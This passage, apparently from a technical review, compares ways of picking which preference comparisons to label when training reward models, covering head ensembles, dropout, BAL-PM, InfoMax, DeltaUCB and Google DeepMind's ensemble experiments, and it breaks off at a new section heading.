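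The two methods with a frozen backbone gained the most from starting with a Skywork model. With an ordinary Qwen 3 backbone, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network to the task. This fits the argument that heads can only use distinctions already in the embedding. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text, and the features that separate a good answer from a slightly worse one may be faint or missing. Fine-tuning on millions of comparisons makes these features easier for a small head to use.

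The team concluded that most earlier studies would have done better with a backbone already tuned for reward. This advice helps little with active learning, because anyone starting with a Skywork model already benefits from 26 million comparisons. Carefully selecting which comparisons to label matters most when labels are scarce, for instance in a specialized field where no such model exists.

Larger backbones raised the score, but with diminishing returns. The team attributed this to overconfidence in the larger models, which the score penalizes. As the models grew, the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident mistakes fell. The smallest models instead tended to predict probabilities near 0.5, although they were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 0.5.

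Calibration differed little between methods. Calibration error was typically below 0.10, and the team's corresponding measure for the upper and lower bounds was usually below 0.04. In one exception, the head ensemble's bounds became much less reliable on the plain 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

The team tested the uncertainty estimates in isolation because training a language model on the rewards would have introduced other sources of variation. They also did not use the estimates to choose labels, so the comparison does not show whether the highest-ranked method would reduce the number of labels needed.

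### Using a head ensemble to choose responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a companion project by some of the same ETH researchers, tested selection rules. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and an ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone estimated the reward and uncertainty of every answer. A selection rule then chose two of the 30 answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers retrained the heads after each batch. Every prompt got a label, so the rules decided which answers to compare but not which prompts to use.

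To evaluate each rule, Melikidze and colleagues trained a new 8-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons the rule produced. They also trained a language model directly on the same comparisons and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the rule chooses two answers | Reward model | Language model |
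|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Largest plausible difference in reward | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair improved the reward model by 0.019 more than random choice, just under the researchers' significance threshold of 0.02. But it made the language model significantly worse, by the smaller threshold of 0.008 used for that test. The rule combines the separate uncertainties of the two answers, so it can select a pair even if all the heads agree on the difference between the answers, and is therefore not a pure test of disagreement about preferences.

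Choosing pairs for a large difference in quality worked much better. The rule in the third row picks the pair in which an optimistic estimate of one answer's quality most exceeds a pessimistic estimate of the other's. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that such pairs give a clearer training signal than two answers of similar quality. With this rule or a related one, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better language models than 60,000 randomly chosen ones. The reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons.

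Most of this benefit probably came from the difference in quality rather than the uncertainty estimates. Taking the judge's best and worst answers did nearly as well without using uncertainty, but it requires much more computation because the judge has to score all 30 answers to each prompt.

### Using dropout to choose comparisons

Dropout did poorly in a recent test in simulated robotics. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained small reward models, with two layers of 64 units, on comparisons between clips of simulated movement, using 12 tasks with 12 random seeds each. Every method began with eight labeled comparisons and chose 60 more by mutual information from a pool of 150,000. A program labeled the comparisons from the true scores, with some deliberate errors.

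Zhou and Biyik measured how well the models predicted held-out preferences over the whole labeling process. Compared with random selection, selection by mutual information raised this measure by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, 0.04 for a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and 0.03 for a method that samples plausible weights for the last layer. For dropout, the measure fell by 0.02, which is consistent with no effect (p = 0.825 in a test for improvement).

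More dropout masks did not reliably help either. In a smaller experiment with three seeds, the final log-likelihood (higher is better) was −0.77 with 5 masks, −0.82 with 50 and −0.63 with 150. An ensemble of five networks reached −0.52.

These networks had no pretrained backbone, so the ensemble had an advantage that an ensemble of fine-tuned models lacks. The drop rate was 0.3, much higher than in the ETH comparison, and dropout was not limited to the last layer. The test supports the objection to dropout as a guide to selection but does not show how large the difference would be for language models.

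Zhou and Biyik's own method tracks plausible weights in a small subspace of the network and updates them after each label. It scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, mostly because it learned better from each label. Selecting which labels to collect added only 0.01 to its score, which was not statistically significant. With labels chosen at random, it would still have beaten the ensemble with selected labels by about 0.04.

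In text classification, dropout has come closer to a full ensemble. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, measured how strongly disagreement correlated with mistakes. On restaurant reviews, the rank correlation was 0.185 for 50 dropout runs and 0.201 for five separately trained models. The ensemble was also slightly ahead on film reviews, hate speech and emotions. Both methods misclassified about 30% of the restaurant reviews. At that error rate, a measure that ranked every mistake above every correct prediction would have had a correlation of 0.79.

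## Two later tests of selecting comparisons by disagreement

When selection by disagreement does not reduce the number of labels needed, the ensemble members may disagree about the wrong comparisons, or the selection rule may use good estimates poorly. Gleave and Irving mostly blamed the estimates. Two later projects used ensembles of small heads on one frozen backbone and focused on the rule. Both found rules that beat random selection by a wide margin on some measures, but selection by uncertainty alone usually did no better than random, and sometimes did worse.

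### Near-copies in a large batch

Melo and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, gave two reasons for the 2022 failure. One was that ensembles and similar approximations give biased estimates of uncertainty in large networks. The other was that raters label comparisons in batches of hundreds, because a team cannot retrain its reward model after every answer. BALD, the rule that picks the highest mutual information, scores each comparison as if it were the only one to be labeled before the next update. Two nearly identical comparisons can therefore both score highly, even though labeling one would make the other much less useful.

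In the earlier example of three members with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the first label provides 0.245 nats of information on average, but a second label on an identical comparison provides only 0.151. If ten identical comparisons were scored separately, their scores would add up to 2.45 nats. The ten labels together cannot provide more than ln 3, or 1.10 nats, because that is enough to identify which of three equally plausible members is right.

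A rule could in principle calculate the mutual information of a whole batch, but the number of possible batches is enormous. Melo and colleagues thought that even approximations that build a batch one comparison at a time were too slow for language models.

Batches drawn from the 2022 experiment's Reddit data are likely to repeat posts, because the 92,858 training comparisons cover only about 14,000 posts. When Melo and colleagues used BALD to choose 320 comparisons at a time, the number of different posts in a typical batch was about 70% of the number of comparisons. In the first batch, BALD picked some posts more than ten times.

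This explanation fits their own BALD results better than it fits the 2022 result. Gleave and Irving drew 16 random candidates for each label and kept one, so a single post had little chance of being picked ten times in a row. Their rule may still have picked the same kinds of post too often.

### Disagreement plus a bonus for new prompts

The Oxford method, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), adds a bonus for variety to the disagreement score. The backbone first processes every prompt and response once, and the team stores the embeddings. It then trains an ensemble of small networks on them, each with hidden layers of 2,048 and 256 units. With the paper's settings, the rule picks the comparison with the highest value of

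I + 0.01 · [ln D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)].

Here I is the mutual information from the ensemble and x is the prompt. D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to its 13th-nearest neighbor, counting both labeled and unlabeled prompts, so it is large for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts closer to x than that neighbor. The digamma function, ψ, grows roughly like a logarithm.

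The first nearby choice lowers the bonus, and therefore the score, by 0.01, the second by a further 0.005 and the third by a further 0.0033. These reductions can matter because differences in mutual information can also be small. If two ensemble members predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their mutual information is 0.020 nats, and a single nearby choice cancels half of it.

After each choice, the program updates only the counts, which is quick. Once it has 320 comparisons, raters label the batch, and the team retrains the heads from new random weights. The backbone never has to run again, so a single graphics processor can finish a full experiment in about a day, even with a very large backbone.

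Melo and colleagues included unlabeled prompts in the distance calculation because it is hard to estimate where prompts are dense or sparse from a small set of chosen prompts. On the Reddit data, this version needed about 20% fewer labels than one that measured distances only among the chosen prompts.

### Savings of 33% and 68%

The tests used the same Reddit and news comparisons as the 2022 experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter backbone and five random seeds. Each rule selected 24,000 comparisons over 75 rounds. Melo and colleagues measured the average log-likelihood of held-out labels, the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike accuracy, this measure improves when a model better predicts how strongly people prefer one summary.

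BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles. With about a quarter of the Reddit labels, it did roughly as well as a model trained on all of them. The reduction on Reddit was 31% to 33% with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

BALD was no better than random selection on Reddit with any of the three backbones, so using a larger one did not make disagreement useful for selection. On the news summaries, BALD beat random selection, but BAL-PM overtook it as labels accumulated. Gleave and Irving had found no benefit over random selection on the same news comparisons, but they had selected only about a sixth as many labels.

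BALD probably got some useful information from disagreement on the Reddit data, since it tied with random selection even though repeated posts wasted part of each batch. If the repeats taught the model nothing, about 224 useful comparisons per batch matched 320 random ones. The repeats probably taught it something, because they could involve different summaries, so the true advantage of the other comparisons was smaller.

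The savings also depend on how often posts repeat in the pool. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the posts, 10,000 random comparisons would cover about 7,400 posts, whereas a rule that always picked a new post would cover 10,000. A team could get that extra coverage without an ensemble by choosing at random and skipping posts already used. Melo and colleagues did not test this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 33% it would have achieved.

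### Tests with parts of the rule changed

The ablations, which changed or removed parts of the rule, show more clearly what the ensemble contributed. Selecting by the bonus alone, without the disagreement score, lowered performance on both datasets. Removing the bonus, which leaves BALD, also lowered performance. Disagreement therefore improved selection once the bonus had dealt with repetition. However, the bonus favors unusual posts, which may be less useful for predicting ordinary ones, so the bonus alone may be a weaker baseline than random choice among new posts.

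Another ablation kept the bonus but replaced mutual information with the entropy of the average prediction, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. This version did much worse, which Melo and colleagues attribute to noisy labels. The result is some of the best evidence that disagreement among heads can separate lack of knowledge from noise. But the scale of the scores could also have contributed. Total entropy probably varies more between comparisons than mutual information does, so if the weight of the bonus stayed at 0.01, the bonus would have had less influence in this version and the batches would have contained more repeats.

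BAL-PM outperformed three versions of BALD on both datasets. These versions add variety by drawing comparisons at random, with higher probabilities for those with more disagreement. They don't always take the comparisons with the most disagreement, but they also don't lower a post's score after it is first chosen.

The bonus also improved selection by Monte Carlo dropout and by a rule that picked responses with extreme rewards. Since it helped with three different scores, the lack of variety was a problem with selecting in batches, not just with this ensemble.

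Early in labeling, the bonus had a large influence on which comparison came first in each batch. As the rule used up the new posts, that influence declined and disagreement mattered more. This order makes sense because heads trained on a few hundred comparisons give poor uncertainty estimates, while the quality of the prompts' embeddings does not change during labeling. Bonus weights ten times higher or lower still worked well, but weights a hundred times higher or lower were noticeably worse.

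### A bonus that uses no preference labels

The bonus depends only on the prompts' embeddings, which the backbone computes before anyone has labeled a comparison, so it can help when every head in a fine-tune ensemble makes the same mistake. BALD doesn't favor posts where this happens, but the bonus can still lead to some of them being sent to raters if they are far from the posts already chosen.

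The drawback is that the bonus is calculated without any information about the reward model's errors. It is the same for every pair of summaries of one post, even if raters would find one pair obvious and another hard. It also does not distinguish kinds of post that the reward model handles well from kinds where it usually fails. Its distances come from the same backbone as the heads' inputs, so a detail that the embeddings leave out cannot affect either term. Melo and colleagues also warn that nonsensical prompts could get a large bonus if their embeddings are widely scattered.

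BAL-PM thus shows that a better selection rule can reduce the number of labels needed, but not that the disagreement was accurate. Unlike Gleave and Irving, who used an oracle, the researchers did not measure how closely disagreement followed the ensemble's errors. They also did not use separately pretrained backbones. Part of the improvement came from covering the pool more evenly, which would help even if the uncertainty estimates were no better than in 2022.

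*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) provides further evidence that the selection rule matters. It trained a linear head on a frozen Gemma 2 backbone, choosing comparisons 50 at a time, and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. The heads were then tested on picking the best of eight chatbot responses to each new prompt. The paper's own rule led to better picks than selective sampling. It had a smaller advantage over D-optimal design, which chooses data to determine a model's weights as precisely as possible.

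Even a good rule for selecting comparisons still needs a reasonable estimate of uncertainty. In the robotics tests by Zhou and Biyik, the same rule helped when the estimates came from an ensemble but not when they came from dropout.

### Choosing the most uncertain pair of answers

BAL-PM chose comparisons from a fixed pool in which the summaries were already paired. Melikidze and colleagues let the selection rule choose any two of 30 answers to each prompt for an AI judge to compare. The answers came from language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their ensemble of heads appears to have used a frozen Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters as its backbone. If so, the heads began with features shaped by millions of earlier comparisons.

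The rule that most resembles selection by disagreement is InfoMax, which picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. Suppose g is the predicted difference between the two rewards, u is the sum of the answers' uncertainties and β sets the width of the intervals. The width of the range is

σ(g + βu) − σ(g − βu).

This formula gives a much larger width to evenly matched answers. With βu = 1, the width is 0.46 if the predicted rewards are equal and 0.10 if they differ by three points. InfoMax can therefore select a near-tie over a pair whose rewards are much more uncertain.

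InfoMax also selected small, old language models unusually often. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large recent models almost always got high scores, so the ensemble's uncertainty about them was low, whereas small models sometimes wrote good answers but often failed. As a result, InfoMax selected many mediocre answers for comparison. On the judge's five-point scale, the preferred answer in its pairs averaged 3.67, compared with 4.52 for random pairs.

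InfoMax's pairs trained a reward model about as well as random pairs did, but they led to a worse language model.

### Differences in quality

The other rules make the reason clearer. Some come from dueling bandits, problems in which a system learns from comparisons while trying to keep choosing good options. Those rules tend to choose two strong answers. The table orders all nine rules by the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers.

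| How the rule chooses two answers | Average difference in judge's score | Reward model improvement | Language model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely best answer and its closest rival | 0.18 | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| Two answers that could each be the best | 0.27 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 0.51 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Best of four random answers and one of the others | 0.94 | 0.287 | 0.036 |
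| At random | 0.96 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 1.63 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| Largest plausible difference in reward (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| One plausible best and one plausible worst | 2.78 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 0.318 | 0.111 |

For language models, every rule with a difference above 1.6 points led to an improvement of at least 0.111, and every rule with a difference below one point led to an improvement of 0.046 or less. Good preferred answers were not enough by themselves. With the rule that chose two possible winners, the preferred answers averaged 4.86, but the rejected ones averaged 4.58, and the language model learned little from comparing them.

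Melikidze and colleagues conclude that reducing uncertainty and finding the best answer are both the wrong goals for collecting this kind of data. They favor pairs that differ clearly in quality, and a further experiment with different sets of answers supports this. When they restricted the rule that picks a plausible best and a plausible worst answer to answers from the 15 largest models, the language model's improvement fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With answers from the five largest and five smallest models, the improvement was 0.090, despite the smaller selection.

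Reward models follow the pattern less closely. The two Qwen models differed substantially in quality, but comparing only their answers produced by far the worst reward model, probably because the data had too little variety. InfoMax produced a slightly better reward model than random selection, even though the answers it paired differed only about half as much in quality. The uncertainty estimates may have made up for the smaller difference, or the wider mix of weak answers may have helped.

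On three other sets of prompts, InfoMax's reward model was better than random selection's on two, by 0.021 and 0.031, and worse on the third, by 0.054, so neither method was consistently better for reward models. The language model trained on InfoMax's data was worse on all three sets, by 0.021 to 0.032. The conclusion that uncertainty is the wrong goal therefore has more support for training language models directly than for training reward models, and the aim in 2022 was to train reward models.

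Even for language models, the advantage of selecting for a large difference depended on the training method. The results in the table come from direct preference optimization. With an alternative called IPO, DeltaUCB improved the language model by 0.126 and random selection improved it by 0.123. With another, SimPO, the figures were 0.175 and 0.166. Random selection needed many more comparisons to reach these gains. InfoMax stayed far behind with both methods, and with IPO its language model lost nearly all its ability to solve school math problems.

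### A poor goal or a poor way to pursue it

The results for InfoMax do not rule out reducing uncertainty as a goal, because a near-tie is often a poor way to reduce it. Take a reward model with a single feature whose true weight is 1, and let Δ be how much two responses differ in that feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label provides about the weight is

Δ² · P(1 − P), where P = σ(Δ).

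The second factor is largest when the two responses tie, but then Δ² is zero. The information is 0.06 when Δ is 0.5, rises to its maximum of 0.44 when Δ is about 2.4, and falls to 0.17 when Δ is 5. At the maximum, 92% of raters would prefer the same response. In this example, a rule that reduced uncertainty efficiently would therefore choose pairs with a fairly clear winner.

InfoMax can pick two uncertain answers even when the heads agree on the difference between them. Selecting comparisons by the mutual information between the label and the choice of head would avoid this problem. Melikidze and colleagues did not test that rule, so their results are stronger evidence against InfoMax than against selection by disagreement in general.

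The labels also differed from those in the summarization experiments. The AI judge scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score always became the preferred one. This removes the variation between human raters but not the judge's mistakes, which are most likely to change the label when two answers are close. In one check on chatbot answers, the judge's labels matched human preferences 62.7% of the time. Near-ties may be less of a problem with a more reliable judge.

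### No test without the uncertainty term

DeltaUCB, the rule that produced the best reward model in the table, also uses uncertainty. It picks the pair with the highest value of g + βu, so a pair can be chosen because its predicted difference is large or because its rewards are uncertain. An obvious test would be to set β to zero, so that the rule compares the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards without estimating uncertainty.

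Melikidze and colleagues tried only β = 1 and β = 2, so they did not test DeltaUCB without its uncertainty term. The closest substitute is the rule that compares the judge's best and worst answers, since DeltaUCB would select the same pair if it had a perfect reward model and no uncertainty term. Averaged over the four sets of prompts, this rule improved the reward model by 0.328 and the language model by 0.12, compared with 0.319 and 0.11 for DeltaUCB. Uncertainty may still help early on, when the predicted rewards are poor and DeltaUCB needs to try answers whose predictions might be wrong.

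The size of DeltaUCB's advantage for reward models is also uncertain. When the team repeated the procedure with five random seeds, the average improvement was 0.282 (standard deviation 0.011), well below the 0.339 in the table and close to the 0.278 for random selection. The team tuned the settings separately for reward models and language models, so the repeated runs may have used settings less suited to reward models. For language models, DeltaUCB averaged 0.101 over the five seeds, still more than twice the result for random selection.

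### Little room for improvement

A study of online preference tuning from April 2026 suggests another reason for null results. Oh and colleagues found that active selection barely beat random selection, and because they used no ensemble, a backbone shared by ensemble members cannot be the cause. They argue that a pretrained language model already has most of the abilities it needs, and that random pairs of its own answers are informative enough to adjust its behavior. Active selection did no better with stronger judges. With three GPT-5 models as judges, a model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 49% to 52% for actively chosen pairs. Their rule looked for large differences in reward, as DeltaUCB does, but all the answers to a prompt came from one model and probably differed less in quality than answers from 30 models. The summarization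 experiment of 2022 also had little room for improvement. Random pairs cannot be enough in every online setting, since researchers at Google DeepMind reported large gains from selecting pairs by variance. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule.

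## Google DeepMind's ensembles of heads: large gains with one shared backbone

Two projects at Google DeepMind put many small heads on one backbone and needed about a tenth as many labels as their baselines. The heads share any flaw in the backbone's embedding, but these results are the best reason to doubt that a shared backbone makes the heads' disagreement useless.

### Ten heads and 100 responses per prompt

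Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, generated new comparisons instead of selecting from an existing pool. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, generated 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two for labeling. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences simulated the human raters. The team updated the reward model being trained after every 32 labels but never changed Gemini Nano. To measure progress, they used this reward model for best-of-100 sampling on new prompts and calculated how often the simulated rater would prefer the result to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

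The reward model had ten heads on Gemini Nano's frozen embedding, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. A penalty pulled each head toward its own random starting weights. The ensemble is a simple epistemic neural network, a network with an extra input that selects one of many plausible predictions. Here that input is the number of a head. Adding more heads brought little further improvement.

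The baseline, passive exploration, sent two random responses to the simulated rater. Boltzmann exploration used a single head and favored responses with high predicted rewards. Infomax chose the pair whose preference probability varied most across the ten heads, much like the maximum-variance rule of 2022. Double Thompson sampling picked a head at random and took its highest-scoring response, then did the same with a second random head. If both responses were the same, it redrew the second head up to 30 times, then used a random response if they still matched.

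For example, suppose response A gets the top score from six heads, B from three and C from one. Double Thompson sampling then compares A with B 71% of the time and almost never uses a response other than these three.

Averaged over five random seeds, double Thompson sampling did best. With about a tenth as many labels, it matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Gemini Nano stayed the same throughout, so an improving language model cannot explain the gain. The team also tried many rules with a single head, including one that always compared the two highest-scoring responses. The best of these, Boltzmann exploration, still did much worse than double Thompson sampling. The differences between heads therefore added useful information that a single head's scores did not provide.

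Infomax started well but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps gathering information about responses that earlier labels have shown to be poor. Best-of-100 sampling depends on ranking the top few responses correctly, and double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on those responses. Melikidze and colleagues, who tested reward models on a general benchmark, found that double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection.

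When the simulated rater in this experiment judged the same pair twice, its two labels matched only 62% of the time on average, compared with 72% for two human labelers in the summarization data. Label noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain why selection failed in 2022. The number of candidates may matter more, since a hundred responses make 4,950 possible pairs for each label, whereas Gleave and Irving chose from 16 comparisons.

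### Predicting several labels at once

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimates directly, by measuring how well the reward model predicted several labels together. An example in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) shows why joint predictions matter. Several options each give a reward half the time, and one more gives a reward either every time or never, with equal odds. Every option has a 50% chance of giving a reward on a single try. Only a joint prediction for two or more tries distinguishes the last option, because its results must all match. That option is also the one worth trying, because a single try reveals whether it always or never gives a reward.

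The test draws two comparisons at random, builds a sequence that repeats them, and measures the log loss on the whole sequence of labels. For example, raters might prefer response A in a comparison with probability 0.9, while a single head predicts 0.5 and an ensemble of two heads predicts 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. On one label, both have a loss of 0.69. On two labels for the same comparison, the single head's loss is 1.39 and the ensemble's expected loss is 1.16, because the ensemble gives more probability to the two labels agreeing.

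After training on 40,000 labels, the ensemble of ten heads predicted individual labels about as well as the single head did, but it was much better at predicting labels jointly. Their similar performance on individual labels suggests that averaging the heads did little for accuracy, so better-chosen labels probably explain most of the higher win rate.

The joint test, which the paper calls a "sanity check", is fairly easy to pass. A single head treats repeated labels as independent, so an ensemble with any informative disagreement among its heads would beat it. If all ten heads predicted 0.5 in the example, the ensemble would tie with the single head, and the comparison would not penalize their shared mistake. The team had also used the joint loss to choose learning rates.

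### One hundred heads with fixed random priors

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They trained the language model along with the reward model, so the responses improved as labels came in.

Their reward model has a main head, which gives the ordinary reward, and 100 ensemble members. Each member consists of two small networks, one that learns from the labels and one whose random weights never change. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer had studied such fixed networks in 2018 under the name randomized prior functions. According to Asghari and colleagues, all these additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. Member k gives a text x the reward

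rₖ(x) = m(x) + pₖ(x) + dₖ(x),

where m is the main head, pₖ the fixed prior and dₖ the trained network.

The table shows what the priors do in a small example where many training comparisons differ in one feature and none differ in another. It gives the reward difference that each part predicts for a new pair of responses.

| | Pair differs in the feature with many comparisons | Pair differs in the feature with none |
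|---|---|---|
| Main head | 2 | 0 |
| Member 1: fixed prior | 1 | 1 |
| Member 1: trained network | −1 | 0 |
| Member 1: total | 2 | 1 |
| Member 2: fixed prior | −1 | −1 |
| Member 2: trained network | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2: total | 2 | −1 |

Where there is data, each trained network learns to cancel its prior, because their sum has to fit the labels. Both members then give a preference probability of 0.88. Where there is no data, the priors remain, and the members give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The usual penalty on large weights would erase this difference between ordinary heads, but it cannot change a fixed prior.

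The prior's influence shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If an ensemble member is linear and is trained with squared error and a penalty of strength λ on its trained weight, then after n comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in a feature, a fraction λ/(n + λ) of the prior remains. For λ = 1, that fraction is 1/2 after one comparison, 1/10 after nine and 1/100 after 99.

Uncertainty should shrink more slowly than this when labels are noisy. If both the prior and the label noise have a variance of 1, exact Bayesian uncertainty falls to a tenth of its starting value after 99 comparisons, not a hundredth. Fixed priors therefore reveal missing data but, on their own, understate the uncertainty that remains when labels are noisy.

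The priors also miss any distinctions that the backbone's embedding leaves out, because they take that embedding as input. Asghari and colleagues reduce this problem by continuing to train the backbone. After each batch of labels, they update the backbone and main head together, then update the 100 trained networks without changing the backbone. The embedding can gain new distinctions this way, but disagreement among the networks still doesn't measure uncertainty about the embedding itself. The paper lists modeling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

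### Choosing the pair with the most disagreement

For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts a preference probability for every pair, and a simulated rater labels the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance. Gleave and Irving used the same measure to choose among comparisons about different posts. Unlike the InfoMax rule that Melikidze and colleagues tested, this measure gives a pair a score of zero if all members predict the same reward difference.

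One prompt in the paper asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The two responses with the least variance were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the two with the most were "positive" and "Neutral." Avoiding pairs of near-copies can save many labels. For example, if 15 of the 16 responses have the same meaning, a random pair includes the different one only one time in eight.

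The team produced this example with the reward model's initial weights, before it had learned from any labels. The members then differed only in the random weights they applied to the embedding, so the rule mostly picked responses whose embeddings were far apart. Simply picking the two responses with the most distant embeddings might give some of the same benefit, but the paper does not test this.

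Each batch contains 64 different prompts with one label each, so the setup also avoids the repeated posts that wasted part of each batch when Melo and colleagues used BALD.

### Online training and uncertainty

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Offline training collects all its labels on responses from the original language model, fits a reward model to them, and only then trains the language model. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects both updating the two models after every 64 labels and using disagreement to choose the pairs.

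Asghari and colleagues tested two methods in between. Periodic training repeats the offline procedure after every 25,600 labels, using new responses from the latest language model. Online training updates both models after every 64 labels. It also generates 16 responses per prompt, but sends two chosen at random to the rater.

Comparing online training with the full method nearly isolates the effect of disagreement. The full method also has a larger main head, but the team reports that a larger head did not improve the other methods. Both online training and the full method add a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevents the sudden loss of performance the team saw in earlier online methods.

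The win-rate curves show a gain from each change. Periodic and online training did much better than offline training, and the full method did best. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also concludes that periodic and online training help but do not match the full method.

The paper reports the tenfold gain only relative to offline training, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing pairs by disagreement. For instance, if online training with random pairs needed 60,000 labels to reach the same win rate, choosing pairs by disagreement would account for a threefold reduction in labels and online training for slightly more than threefold.

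Theory also suggests that online training can work well without uncertainty estimates. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that following the current estimates, without adjusting for uncertainty, is efficient in both online and offline settings. Such guarantees are about how performance improves as data grows, so a better selection rule could still reduce the number of labels needed.

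The language model learns from the main head alone, and the 100 ensemble members affect only which pairs get labels. The gain from disagreement, whatever its size, therefore did not come from averaging, which produced most of the best-of-n gain that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

The maximum-variance rule worked well, even though infomax had fallen behind in 2024. One possible reason is that the language model improved during this experiment, so poor responses became rarer and the rule had fewer chances to waste labels on them. Asghari and colleagues do not report a comparison with double Thompson sampling.

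### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues expect their method to do as well with a million labels as offline training does with a billion, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation from a training set of 200,000 prompts with one label each. A million labels is five times as many as they used, and a billion is 5,000 times as many.

They fitted each win-rate curve with the formula

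w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method. The formula assumes that the win rate keeps rising toward 100%. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n labels of the new method grows as n raised to the ratio of the two values of b. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. A modest error in the fitted curves would therefore change the projection a great deal.

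### Simulated raters and a missing measurement

The simulated rater in the 2026 experiment was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter model that learned from it, so its choices were probably harder to imitate than those of a small simulator. But it always chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with one fixed reward per response, whereas human raters can differ from each other in consistent ways. The same simulator judged the final responses, so any bias it had learned, such as a preference for long answers, would not show up in the win rates.

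Neither DeepMind paper reports how closely disagreement followed the reward model's errors on individual comparisons. The researchers could have repeated Gleave and Irving's oracle test, because the simulator calculates an exact preference probability for every pair.

An estimate that correlates only weakly with error can still save many labels when there are many candidates and some are nearly worthless to label. With the 2022 correlation of 0.36 and the same normal assumption as before, the pair with the most disagreement out of 120 independent ones would typically have a larger error than about four fifths of the others. Neither project tried separately pretrained backbones, so more varied ensemble members might have saved even more labels.

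### Choosing prompts by disagreement

Asghari and colleagues took prompts in random order and left choosing among them to future work. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tested a way to choose, using 20 heads on one shared encoding of each text. For each of 128 prompts in a batch, the language model writes 20 responses, and each head votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are widely split, an outside reward model labels a pair of responses. If they mostly agree, the ensemble's average prediction supplies the label. Those synthetic labels train only the language model, so the heads never learn from their own predictions.

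The main control sent the same share of prompts to the outside rater but chose them at random. In three runs with a language model of about a billion parameters, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of outside labels and did better overall in each run. Selecting prompts by disagreement therefore worked with one shared backbone, but two effects contributed to the gain. The outside rater labeled the prompts on which the heads disagreed, and the ensemble avoided labeling those prompts itself. Random assignment loses both advantages, so the control does not show how much the outside labels improved the reward model.

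AERO also needed fewer labels than SEA, an earlier method from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) that uses an ensemble to choose pairs of responses. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, AERO scored 15.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, after 31,500 outside labels, while SEA scored 14.2% after 45,300. With two Llama models, the methods scored nearly the same, but AERO again used fewer labels, by about a third or more.

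Singhal and colleagues also checked the ensemble's own labels during the first 100 rounds of a separate run. For prompts where the heads mostly agreed, the program had picked the pair of responses with the most confident average prediction. The outside rater gave the same label as the ensemble for 76.4% of 6,381 such pairs. This rater always prefers the response with the higher reward, so its labels contain no random noise, and each mismatch reflects something the ensemble had not learned. Nearly a quarter of the ensemble's labels were therefore wrong even when its heads mostly agreed. Singhal and colleagues do not give the error rate for prompts with high disagreement, which would show how well the split separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

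## Other ways to make the members differ

In the check by Singhal and colleagues, nearly a quarter of the ensemble's labels were wrong, although its 20 heads mostly agreed. Members that differed more might have disagreed on some of the mislabeled pairs. Separate pretraining produces such members, but few teams can afford it, and fixed random priors change only how the heads use one shared embedding. Other proposals are to vary the adapters, the training runs or the model family, or to search for texts on which the members disagree.

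### Adapters with a reward for diversity

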